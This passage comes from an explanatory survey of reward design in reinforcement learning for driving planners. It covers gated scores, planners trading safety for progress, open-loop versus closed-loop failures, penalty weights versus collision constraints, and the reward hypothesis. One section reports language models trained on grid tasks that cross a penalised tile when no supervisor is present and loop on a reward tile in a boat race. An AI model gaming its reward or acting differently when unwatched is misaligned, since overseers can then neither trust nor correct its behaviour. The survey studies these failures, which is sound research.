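Both ReCogDrive planners scored higher after training but drove in the wrong direction more often and kept to their lanes less well. Qwen-Drive's change on the direction check is too small to distinguish from chance. The check gives full marks for less than 2 metres of wrong-way driving, half marks for 2 to 6 metres, and none beyond that. ReCogDrive-2B's drop of 0.013 on this check therefore means that a net 1.3% to 2.6% of plans got worse, depending on how far they went the wrong way.

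On a harder set of 450 scenes, ReCogDrive-2B's score for staying on the road, a rule with a gate, rose from 0.827 to 0.907, while its score for direction, a rule without one, fell from 0.984 to 0.956. The planner may have lost a habit it had copied from human drivers, which nothing in the reward reinforced, so the drop doesn't prove that driving the wrong way earned it points.

NoRD is the counterexample, because it improved on all three measures. The share of its plans that passed both gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among the plans that passed, progress hardly changed, and the average planned speed fell slightly. NoRD raised its score mainly by avoiding collisions and staying on the road, which the gates are meant to encourage. It started from a much lower score than the other planners, so it had more failures to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human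 driving, which may have kept it from learning strange manoeuvres, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

The same weakness appears without any further training. TOAD, another method in the study, leaves the network unchanged and searches for a trajectory with a high predicted score. After one round of search, the top candidate's actual score had risen by 0.008, but its direction score had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's full procedure also penalises straying far from the planner's original proposals, so it does not necessarily choose the top candidate. The trajectories it finally chose kept to the correct direction more often. In a later version, whose search objective includes direction, compliance rose very slightly. That version also uses a different network and different weights, so the added term may not be the only cause.

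Training can also omit traffic lights. *AXE* (2026) describes a planner that chooses trajectories based on how well they avoid collisions, stay on the road, make progress and resemble human driving. Its training labels do not include the state of traffic lights, and its developers warn that it can drive through a red light.

### More progress, less safety

In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) further trained AutoDrive-P³, a planner that had learned to imitate human drivers, using the gated NAVSIM score as its planning reward. Driving became more dangerous even by the score's own measures, with more collisions and departures from the road. Progress rose from 81.7 to 88.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the total score fell from 87.8 to 85.7.

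Since the total score fell, this behaviour was a result of poor learning rather than a shortcut that the score rewarded. Ye and colleagues explain that progress is the easiest part of the score to raise, so the planner learned to drive aggressively first and then struggled to become safe again.

The researchers compared this training with training on a safety-centred reward, which is zero if the car causes a serious collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, it gives points for passing those two checks and for finishing close to where the human driver finished. They tried each reward alone, and then the two in sequence.

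| Training | No collision | On road | Time to collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety reward only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| NAVSIM score, then safety reward | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

The planner trained in sequence has the highest overall score, but it is less safe on all three safety measures than the planner trained only on the safety reward. It loses 1.4 points for collisions, compared with 0.9 for the safety-only planner. It still scores higher overall because it gets 7.4 more points for progress, which has a weight of 5/12 and so adds about 3 points to the total. The gates still allow a planner to trade safety for progress in this way, so a team that chooses by overall score will choose the planner that crashes more.

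Ye and colleagues made a similar choice when they designed the safety reward. Adding a time-to-collision term raised all three safety measures a little but lowered progress from 88.9 to 86.9. The total score fell to 91.2, so they left the term out.

### Changing the reward

Gates and pass-or-fail checks give no credit for a safety margin. A car that misses a pedestrian by a few centimetres gets the same collision score as one that leaves two metres, and it may score higher overall if it also gets further along the road. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *FlowR2A* that high-scoring trajectories tend to lie at the edge of the hard limits. Their planner learns to generate a trajectory that matches a requested set of scores. In an early version, requesting a higher total score made the overall results worse, because the planner drove more aggressively and crossed the limits.

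The researchers replaced the single marks for time to collision and staying on the road with values for every moment of the trajectory, to show the planner more precisely when a plan becomes dangerous. They also added a little noise to the progress mark and the total score during training, so that the planner would rely on them less. The finished system chose among 60 candidates and scored 92.8 on NAVSIM, with 98.8 for avoiding collisions and 90.1 for progress. It does not use reinforcement learning, but asking the planner for a high score puts similar pressure on it.

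In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed a reward before training on it because they saw two loopholes. Their benchmark compares a planned trajectory with up to three others that human raters have scored. Its score uses only the positions after 3 and 5 seconds, so a car could swerve in between without losing points. It also counts only the best match, so a planner could learn to copy whichever highly rated trajectory was easiest.

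For training, the researchers checked the position at every second from 1 to 5. They also replaced the best match with a weighted average over the raters' trajectories. The weights depend only on the raters' marks, so the planner cannot change them by moving closer to one trajectory. On the original measure, the planner's rating rose from 7.696 to 8.211 in scenes it had not trained on. That gain also reflects a new way of sampling more varied manoeuvres, so it does not isolate the effect of closing the loopholes. The rating reflects which driving the raters preferred, not the number of collisions.

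### When the planner has to live with its own plans

NAVSIM scores one four-second plan at a time, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Researchers call this *open-loop* testing. A real car follows only the first part of a plan, then makes a new one from new sensor readings, so an error in one plan changes the starting situation for the next. A *closed-loop* test includes this replanning, and some of the gains from reinforcement learning disappear in it.

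In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a published planner to a new vehicle and new streets. They tested it in 90 four-second events, and chose half of these because the original planner had failed on them in open loop. The adapted planner made a new plan about every half second.

| Training | Open-loop score | Successful events | Events with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
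| Original planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of local drivers | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on whole plans | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on executed driving | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

Training on the score of whole plans gave the best open-loop result and the worst closed-loop one. The numbers are small, as collision rates of 7.8% and 12.2% over 90 events amount to 7 and about 11 collisions, but the researchers found a likely cause. After imitation, the planner tended to begin each plan 0.64 m/s faster than the car was already going, and reinforcement learning did not correct this, leaving the difference at 0.70 m/s. Such an error has little effect on the score. When the researchers added 1 m/s to only the first part of human trajectories, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. In closed loop, however,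 the car drives only that first part before it gets a new plan, so it speeds up again each time.

The planner's progress score fell slightly, and most of the gain in its open-loop score came from comfort, so it was not trading safety for progress here. Its reward did not capture the part of the plan that mattered most. The researchers fixed this by scoring the driving that results from repeated planning, which alone raised the success rate to 94.4%. Adding a reward for starting each plan with a human-like change of speed raised it to 95.2%. The reversal did not occur when they repeated the experiment on NAVSIM data, where reinforcement learning on whole plans reduced collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%.

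The result can also depend on how a simulator turns plans into motion. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu and colleagues tested the same planners in 288 closed-loop scenes, using two methods to move the car. Playback puts the car at its planned position for half a second later. The other method uses a controller to steer a simple model of a car along the planned path. With the controller, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 0.697 to 0.834 and cut the number of scenes in which it left the road from 66 to 27. With playback, the same training lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.398 and raised road departures from 26 to 111. Both ReCogDrive planners also improved with the controller and got worse with playback, while NoRD and TOAD improved with both methods.

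In an earlier playback test, 82.6% of the plans Qwen-Drive made after reinforcement learning included slowing down after the first half second. But the car never reached that part of the plan, because by then a new plan had replaced it, usually with a higher speed. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

A real car cannot jump to a planned position, so using a controller is probably more realistic than playback. The playback results are therefore weak evidence of what these planners would do on a street. They suggest that part of the gain depends on a controller that smooths out faults in the plans, although the researchers did not isolate that effect. The researchers also chose scenes in which another planner had failed, and the other road users did not react to the car.

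A planner's average closed-loop score can improve even when the planner causes more collisions. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) tested a component, trained on open-loop scores to judge trajectories, that helped a planner choose among eight candidates. In 100 simulated scenes, the average gated score and progress both rose and the car left the road less often, but collisions increased slightly. Both failures close a gate, so fewer road departures can offset more collisions in the average score.

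### Language models in small grids

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether language models choosing moves on a small text grid behave like driving planners, which learn from millions of examples and produce smooth paths. They used reinforcement learning on the visible reward to train four versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. None of the models scored well on either the visible or the hidden measure before training, so any later gap between the two came from the training.

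In the grid where a tile carries a visible penalty only under supervision, the models scored higher on the visible reward than on the hidden one. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden one. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 and 10. Both gaps are about 15 points, as expected if the models cross the tile whenever the supervisor is absent. In the boat race, both models learned to step back and forth on one arrow tile, earning about 22 visible points while making almost no progress around the track.

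The researchers attribute both results to poor exploration, saying the models found a rewarding strategy at once and never tried the safe one. They tried several remedies on the smaller models, including prompting them to question the obvious move, giving them a longer record of past moves and providing more detailed feedback on individual steps, but none worked.

Poor exploration can explain why a model would cross the tile under supervision, but even a model that had explored the safe path would have no reason to prefer it when the supervisor is absent. In the boat race, stepping back and forth earns almost the same visible reward as sailing laps. More exploration cannot correct a reward function that gives the wrong behaviour more reward than the right one, or nearly the same amount.

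In the island grid, by contrast, the visible reward matches the true objective. The smaller models still learned to walk into the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, since both end the episode. The step penalty strengthened the mistake, because a model that drowned early lost fewer points than one that wandered until time ran out. This resembles the car that crashes to stop its time penalties, except that the models could have scored much higher by reaching the goal. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but it did not do so reliably in the other runs.

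## Does a constraint do anything that a larger penalty cannot?

A larger safety penalty can stop an agent from taking an unsafe shortcut, but a limit on collisions can select policies that a fixed penalty weight cannot. Once the weight passes 12,000, the delivery robot switches from the fast route straight to the slow one, and no weight makes it take the middle route. A collision limit also specifies how much danger the designers accept.

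### A route that no weight selects

The table gives each route's expected return at five penalty weights.

| Penalty weight | Fast | Middle | Slow | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −350 | −400 | −420 | fast |
| 10,000 | −400 | −420 | −420 | fast |
| 12,000 | −420 | −428 | −420 | fast and slow tie |
| 13,333 | −433 | −433 | −420 | slow |
| 20,000 | −500 | −460 | −420 | slow |

The middle route takes 80 seconds longer than the fast one and avoids 6 collisions per 1,000 trips, so it beats the fast route only if the weight is above 80 / 0.006, or 13,333. It takes 40 seconds less than the slow route and adds 4 collisions per 1,000 trips, so it beats the slow route only if the weight is below 40 / 0.004, or 10,000. No weight meets both conditions. Engineers who tuned the weight by trial and error would see the collision rate drop straight from 10 per 1,000 trips to zero, and might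 wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

The reason is visible on a graph where each route is a point, with collisions per 1,000 trips on the horizontal axis and travel time on the vertical axis. Lower and further left is better. A penalty weight sets the slope of a straight line, and the route it selects is the first point the line touches as it moves up from below. At 4 collisions, the line through the fast and slow routes is at 372 seconds. The middle route also has 4 collisions but takes 380 seconds, so it lies above that line, and a line rising from below touches one of the other routes first, whatever its slope. If the middle route took 370 seconds, any weight between 11,667 and 12,500 would select it.

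A weighted sum can therefore reach only the *convex envelope* of the trade-off curve, which is the boundary a string would follow if pulled tight underneath the points. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) demonstrates this with a smooth curve. The task is to choose x from 0 to π/2 so that cos x is as small as possible while sin x stays at or below a limit. Here cos x can represent travel time and sin x danger, since raising x lowers the first and raises the second. With a limit of 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = π/6, where the "time" is 0.87.

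Replacing the limit with a fixed weight c means minimising cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the danger is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where there is no danger but the time rises to 1. At c = 1 the two ends tie. The trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges upwards, so every point between its ends lies above the envelope. Designers can't easily tell whether their own problem has such a bulge. Ramirez and colleagues point out that designers would need to know the curve near the limit, which would require solving the constrained problem.

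If the curve has no bulge, some penalty weight gives the constrained solution, but designers still have to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights over six orders of magnitude. The average was 54% or less with the 14 smallest weights and 75% or more with the six largest. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt requires another training run.

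Sisask and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by giving the driving policy its collision weight as an input and varying that weight from car to car during training. Users can then try many weights on one finished policy. Each setting still maximises a weighted sum, so this method cannot reach a policy above the envelope. In their reward, the loss from a collision also jumps at a weight of 0.5, because hitting another vehicle ends the trip only at that weight or above. At 10 m/s, a car with a weight of 0.49 loses 0.98 points in a collision and can go on collecting waypoint rewards. With a weight of 0.5, it loses 1 point and all the remaining waypoint rewards, worth 0.25 points each.

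### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more safety costs, each with a limit, to an ordinary one. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, define the goal as finding the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i.

Here J(π) is the expected return, Jᵢ(π) is the expected sum of the i-th cost over a trip, and dᵢ is the limit on that cost. Rewards and costs are discounted at the same rate. A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. For the delivery robot, the reward is −1 per second and the only cost is 1 per collision, with no discounting. A limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips means d = 0.005.

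A policy with 5.1 collisions per 1,000 trips exceeds the limit and is not feasible, however much time it saves. Once a policy is within the limit, at 4.9 collisions for example, it gains nothing by being safer.

### Tossing a coin

If the robot must take the same route on every trip, the middle route, at 380 seconds, is the best choice under a limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips. But the definition limits only the average number of collisions, and a policy may choose its actions at random. Suppose the robot picks either the fast or the slow route before each trip, with equal probability. It then averages 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, which meets the limit, and 360 seconds per trip, which is 20 seconds faster than the middle route.

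More generally, for a limit of d collisions per 1,000 trips, with d between 0 and 10, the best policy takes the fast route on a fraction d/10 of trips and the slow route on the rest, averaging 420 − 12d seconds. These mixtures lie on the straight line between the two routes. Randomising therefore removes the dent in the trade-off curve, and the middle route is no longer worth taking. Mixing would have the same effect in the cosine example if it were allowed. A coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2 would give an average danger of 0.5 and an average time of 0.5, well below the 0.87 without mixing.

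Csaba Szepesvári gives an even smaller example in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). An agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. It must maximise a main reward while keeping the average of a second reward at or above 0. In the right state it can only stay, which earns 1 point of each reward. In the left state, staying earns nothing, and moving right earns 1 point of the main reward but loses 1 point of the second.

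Suppose the agent starts on the left in 80% of runs. Always moving breaks the limit, with an average second reward of −0.6, while always staying earns an average main reward of only 0.2. The best policy moves with probability 0.25, which brings the average second reward to exactly 0 and raises the average main reward to 0.4.

The best probability also depends on how often the agent starts in each state. If it starts on the left in 60% of runs, it should move with probability 2/3. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained one may not, because safe runs can offset dangerous ones. If half of the delivery robot's trips were indoors and never caused a collision, a limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips overall would let it take the fast route on every outdoor trip.

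Szepesvári notes that random choices are hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving because they raise questions of accountability and explainability. A pedestrian hit on the fast route might learn that the robot would have taken a safer route if the coin had landed the other way. The robot could instead alternate between the two routes, which gives the same averages and is easy to reproduce, but the pedestrian would be unlikely to find that more acceptable.

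Ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder to solve. If policies may randomise, engineers with a complete model and finitely many states can write the problem as a *linear program*, which has efficient solution methods. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the return and the costs are weighted sums of these frequencies. Without randomness, the policy must always take the same action in a given state. A map with 50 junctions and two exits at each allows about 10¹⁵ such policies.

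Szepesvári presents a proof by Eugene Feinberg that deciding whether any non-random policy meets the limits is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case. Finding the best such policy is at least as hard. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a tour of a road network can visit every junction exactly once and return to its start. The agent earns a point whenever it leaves the start, and two limits together fix its discounted return at one value. The agent can achieve that value only by returning after exactly as many steps as there are junctions, which requires completing the tour.

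### How weights can solve a constraint

Many methods for training constrained policies still use a penalty weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. They raise it while the policy exceeds the limit and lower it when the policy is below the limit. This may seem to contradict the earlier result that no weight selects the middle route or the coin toss.

The explanation lies in the tie at 12,000. With a multiplier λ, the robot maximises

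−(travel time) − λ × (collision probability − 0.005).

At λ = 12,000, the fast route scores −300 − 60 = −360 and the slow route scores −420 + 60 = −360. Every mixture of the two also scores −360, the same as the return of the coin toss. The multiplier therefore gives the return of the best permitted policy, but it does not identify that policy. A robot trained with the weight fixed at 12,000 could take the fast route on every trip, cause 10 collisions per 1,000 trips, and still have the highest possible score.

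Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier is enough, and compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice breaks even with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She can prevent Bob from exploiting her only by mixing the three options evenly.

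The multiplier corresponds to Bob. If the robot takes the fast route on more than half of its trips, it exceeds the limit, and raising the multiplier lowers its score. If it takes the fast route less often, lowering the multiplier to zero lowers its score, because the robot no longer gets credit for its unused allowance. Changing the multiplier makes no difference only when the robot chooses by coin toss. A method that keeps adjusting the weight can therefore find a policy that is not the unique best one under any fixed weight, although it may swing between the two routes instead of settling.

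A fixed weight is enough when the desired policy is at one end of the line. Any weight above 12,000 gives the slow route, which is also the solution for a limit of 0. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that in convex problems, where the trade-off curve has no bulge, the constrained solution also minimises the weighted sum if the weight equals the correct multiplier. This result rarely applies to training a neural network, because that problem is rarely convex.

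They also exempt from their criticism a penalty that applies only to the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit. Suppose the robot lost nothing for the first 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, and W points for each collision beyond that. Any W above 12,000 would make the coin toss the single best policy, and if the robot had to keep to one route, any W above 16,000 would make the middle one best. Raising W further would change nothing, so the designers would not need to find an exact value. But nobody can calculate this penalty from a single trip, because it depends on the policy's average over many trips. It also includes the limit, so it is better understood as a way of solving the constrained problem than as an alternative to it.

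### Very large penalties

If a harm is so serious that designers don't want any compromise, they may only need a penalty larger than any possible gain from saving time. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large this penalty must be for a driving agent called SAGE. A safety violation ends the episode with a penalty of C points. The paper assumes that once the car is on course for a violation, it happens within H steps.

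The most a car can earn in that position is the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by the loss of C. The least it can earn by staying safe is the lowest possible reward, r_min, at every step forever. Leaving aside a further term for predicted risk, every violating trajectory scores below every safe one if

C > (r_max − r_min) / (γ^H × (1 − γ)) − r_max / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 11 if H is 10 steps, 173 if H is 100, and 15,000 if H is 500. The required penalty grows so quickly because discounting shrinks a loss that comes later. An earlier system with some of the same developers, described by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, uses the same formula.

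This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to individual trajectories, while an agent chooses between policies whose results depend partly on chance. No trip by the delivery robot takes longer than 420 seconds, so a collision penalty of 500 ranks every trip with a collision below every trip without one. Yet with that penalty, the fast route's expected return is −305, far better than the slow route's −420, because 99% of its trips end without a collision. The penalty must exceed 12,000 before the robot changes its route. If an action causes a crash only 1% of the time, the penalty has to be 100 times as large as it would if the crash were certain.

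On a real street, even the slow route carries some risk. Suppose it causes 1 collision per 10,000 trips. Then no delivery route is certain to avoid collisions, so the guarantee no longer separates safe routes from unsafe ones. A weight above about 12,100 still makes the slow route better than the fast one, which may be all the designers need. But the weight does not define an acceptable level of risk. As the weight grows, smaller reductions in risk justify longer delays.

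Agents trained with these penalties still crash. In 100 test scenarios based on recorded traffic, SAGE had a collision rate of 8.8%, which rose to 13.2% when the researchers made the surrounding traffic more dangerous. A standard learning agent had rates of 21.2% and 43.8% in the same tests. In simulated city traffic, the 2025 system collided on 4% of trips on average, compared with 12% for the standard agent and 10% for a version of that agent with a Lagrange multiplier.

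Both systems also predict danger and use a multiplier to keep the predicted risk below a limit, and SAGE learns from an expert that takes over in dangerous moments, so we can't tell from the results how much the large penalty contributed. The results do show that neither a large penalty nor a constraint guarantees zero collisions in practice. The 2025 paper suggests that constrained methods often fall short because violations become rarer as the agent improves, leaving it too few examples to learn from.

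### Agents that refuse to move

A large enough penalty can make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose the delivery robot can refuse a trip but loses 3,600 points for doing so, and the slow route causes 1 collision per 10,000 trips. A fully trained robot would refuse only if the penalty weight were above 31.8 million, which makes one collision as bad as about a year of travel time.

The threshold is much lower early in training. If the robot still crashes on half of its trips along the slow route, refusing to drive has the higher return at any weight above 6,360, so a weight of 13,000 would teach it not to drive.

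The staged increase that Knox and colleagues suggest would in principle avoid this. Designers could start with a weight of 5,000 and raise it to 13,000 once the robot crashed on only 5% of its trips, because refusing would then earn a higher reward only at weights above 63,600.

Raising the penalty weight in stages resembles adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, but the staged increase ends at a weight the designers have chosen, while the multiplier settles when the policy meets its safety limit. Belouadah and colleagues note that penalty methods often need large weights, and that without careful tuning they produce policies that are too cautious or keep breaking the limit.

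A constraint can cause refusal too. If the limit were 0 and every route carried some risk, refusing would be the only feasible policy. If the limit were 1 collision per 20,000 trips, the robot could take the slow route on half its trips and would have to refuse the rest.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, built a model of simulated traffic that lets users request cars with better scores for safety, speed or other measures. The speed measure penalises high speeds, and when an early version was asked for a better speed score, 76% of the simulated road users stalled. The finished model largely avoided this. When it was asked for more safety, its road users kept 97.9% of the recorded speed and stalled only 0.9 percentage points more often than usual. The early failure illustrates how an agent can satisfy a penalty by stopping, although the penalty was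 on speed, not collisions.

### A level that outsiders can check

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit makes designers more accountable. A regulator can test whether a policy meets a limit of "at most 5 collisions per 1,000 trips", and the public can object to that limit. A penalty weight of 13,000 doesn't specify a collision rate. If an engineer lowered it to 11,000, the change would look like routine tuning, but the delivery robot would go from no collisions to 10 per 1,000 trips. To allow the same increase under a constraint, the engineer would have to change the limit from 0 to 10, which is much harder to overlook.

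A penalty weight can be partly interpreted by calculating an indifference point, as Knox and colleagues do. This is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good under the reward. It is the highest crash rate at which driving is still worthwhile, not a prediction of how often the trained policy will crash. Designers could also publish a collision target, train with an ordinary penalty, and test the finished policy against the target. This would provide most of the accountability of a constraint without a constrained training method. So the case for stating a limit is stronger than the case for any particular way of meeting it.

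The limit may also be impossible to meet. The training method of Belouadah and colleagues relies on the assumption that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. If none does, a multiplier may grow without end, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful warning. A fixed penalty gives no such warning, but it does produce a policy. Designers may prefer a slightly too dangerous robot they can examine to a training run that never settles.

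Meeting a limit in training does not guarantee meeting it later. If the fast route actually caused 12 collisions per 1,000 trips instead of 10, the coin toss would lead to 6 collisions and break the limit. SAGE's collision rate rose from 4.8% in its training scenarios to 8.8% in new ones. Ramirez and colleagues accept this objection but point out that penalties do nothing to solve it. The standard agent's rate in the SAGE tests also rose, from 18.9% to 21.2%.

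Finally, a limit may be sharper than the designers can justify. Under a limit of 5, the delivery robot has 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, even though spending 12 more seconds per trip would prevent one of them. Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold, and constraints for requirements that designers will not trade away. Designers could also combine the two by setting a limit and adding a moderate penalty for each collision within it.

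### Can one reward express every goal?

The dispute bears on a broader claim, the *reward hypothesis*. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If this is true, a suitable reward should be able to replace any constraint. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints, because they cannot be solved just by adding the separate rewards together.

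Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them, and prove that a single reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
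- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth, about time, requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiply the difference in their value by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

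Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint can violate independence and continuity, and the delivery robot's constraint violates both. With a limit of 5, the slow route is preferred to the fast route because the fast route is not permitted. Suppose each route is then mixed half and half with the slow route. Mixing the slow route with itself changes nothing, so it still takes 420 seconds. Mixing the fast route with the slow route gives the coin toss, which is permitted and takes 360 seconds on average. The coin toss is therefore preferred to the slow route, which reverses the original preference and violates independence.

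Continuity fails because no gamble between the coin toss and the fast route is exactly as good as the slow route, even though the slow route is worse than the coin toss and better than the fast route. Adding even a small chance of the fast route to the coin toss breaks the limit and makes the gamble worse than the slow route. With no added chance, the robot has the coin toss itself, which is better than the slow route.

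Constraints can be reasonable despite these violations. A company that runs a fleet under a yearly limit has good reason to consider its other trips when judging one. But a pedestrian on the fast route is no safer because the robot took the slow route the day before. For that pedestrian, it is sensible to require independence, and a limit on the average does not satisfy that requirement.

Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023). They require a reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original goal, and prove that if any single reward can do this for a goal with several objectives, a weighted sum of the objectives can. They also consider a goal that ranks policies below a safety threshold by their safety, and policies that meet the threshold by their performance. No single reward gives this order except in trivial cases, such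 as when every policy meets the threshold or when safety and performance always rank policies the same way.

Requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly is strict, but Skalse and Abate defend the requirement because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the imperfect ones matters too. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward exists for any non-random policy whose actions depend only on the current state. For example, the delivery robot's designers could subtract 200 points for entering either the fast or the slow route, which would give the middle route the highest return. But they would have to know in advance that they wanted the middle route. The reward would also no longer depend on collisions, so the robot would keep taking the middle route even if roadworks made it dangerous.

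## Should a safety limit hold on average, on every trip or at every moment?

Under an average limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, the delivery robot does best by tossing a coin to choose between the fast and slow routes, because its safe trips offset its dangerous ones. Designers who object to this can apply the limit to each trip or each moment instead. They also have to decide how low to set the limit, which people disagree about on moral as well as technical grounds.

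### Five kinds of limit

Let cₜ be the safety cost at step t, and C the total over a whole trip. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers most of the limits in this table.

| Limit on | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | Over many trips, the average cost is at most d. |
| Chance of exceeding a budget | P(C > B) ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of trips cost more than B. |
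| Average of the worst cases | CVaR(C) ≤ k | The costliest trips, for example the worst 1%, cost at most k on average. |
| Every possible trip | P(C ≤ B) = 1 | No trip ever costs more than B. |
| Every moment | cₜ ≤ b for every t | The cost is at most b at every step of every trip. |

CVaR stands for *conditional value at risk*. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) limits a closely related quantity, the expected excess over a budget. A trip within the budget counts as zero, and any other trip counts as the amount by which it exceeds the budget. If exactly 1% of trips exceed the budget, the CVaR of the worst 1% is the budget plus 100 times the expected excess.

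For the delivery robot, the average, chance and CVaR limits can be equivalent. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and no trip has more than one collision. The expected cost is then the probability of a collision. Limiting the average cost to 0.005, the chance of any collision to 0.005, or the average cost of the worst 1% of trips to 0.5 sets the same requirement, so all three limits permit the coin toss.

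A limit on the average and a limit on each trip can give different results when some collisions are worse than others. Suppose a bump has a cost of 1 and an injury has a cost of 100. An alley with 100 bumps per 1,000 trips and a crossing with one injury per 1,000 trips both have an average cost of 0.1, so an average limit cannot distinguish them. A rule that at most 1 trip in 2,000 may have a cost above 50 excludes only the crossing. The average cost of the worst 1% of trips also separates them, at 1 for the alley and 10 for the crossing. If the injury were instead a death with a cost of 10,000, the chance of a trip exceeding 50 would stay the same, but the average of the worst 1% would rise to 1,000.

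Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, warn that the best policy under an average limit may mix rare catastrophes with needless caution the rest of the time. In their simulated driving task, the agent with an average limit had a mean cost slightly below the budget, but single trips often exceeded the budget, sometimes more than doubling it. The agent with a limit on the expected excess over the budget had almost no excess and gave up relatively little return.

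A limit on every possible trip rules out any policy that could exceed the budget, even by chance. A budget of 0 collisions leaves only the slow route, while a budget of 1 excludes nothing, because no trip has more than one collision. Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite penalty on trips over the budget leads to the same best policy as this limit. They also point out that the agent has to take account of how much of the budget it has already used. For example, an electric car with a full battery may take a detour that a nearly empty one at the same junction must avoid.

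Batteries also show why McMahan distinguishes "anytime" limits, which apply to the running total at every step. If driving adds to the energy cost and charging subtracts from it, a car could run flat halfway, recharge, and still meet a limit on the trip's final total. The distinction doesn't matter for collisions, because their running total never falls.

A limit at every moment is most useful when the cost measures danger, because a robot that has already hit someone can no longer comply. The designers could set the limit at a risk of 20 collisions per million seconds of travel. The fast route averages 33, so it must exceed the limit at some point. The middle route averages about 11, so it stays within the limit if its danger is spread evenly, but not if all of it comes from one ten-second road crossing.

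A limit on risk at every moment is not always the strictest, because it doesn't cap the risk over a whole trip. A robot with a constant rate of 20 collisions per million seconds would have 6 collisions per 1,000 trips if each trip lasted 300 seconds, and 20 if each lasted 1,000 seconds.

One practical reason to use the average limit is that it is easier to compute with if policies may randomise. For chance limits and limits on every trip, the problem is NP-hard even with randomisation. McMahan proves that efficient algorithms can still find a policy that achieves at least the best permitted return and exceeds the limit by no more than a small chosen margin.

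### Who bears the risk

The average, chance and CVaR limits judge the policy as a whole, so none of them stops the robot from tossing a coin. To prevent it, the designers can apply the limit after the robot has picked its route:

P(collision, given the route taken) ≤ 0.005 on every trip.

This rules out the fast route, which has a collision probability of 0.010 whenever the robot takes it, and makes the middle route the best choice.

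| Limit | Best choice | Average time | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per 1,000 on average | Coin toss between fast and slow | 360 s | 5 | People on the fast route |
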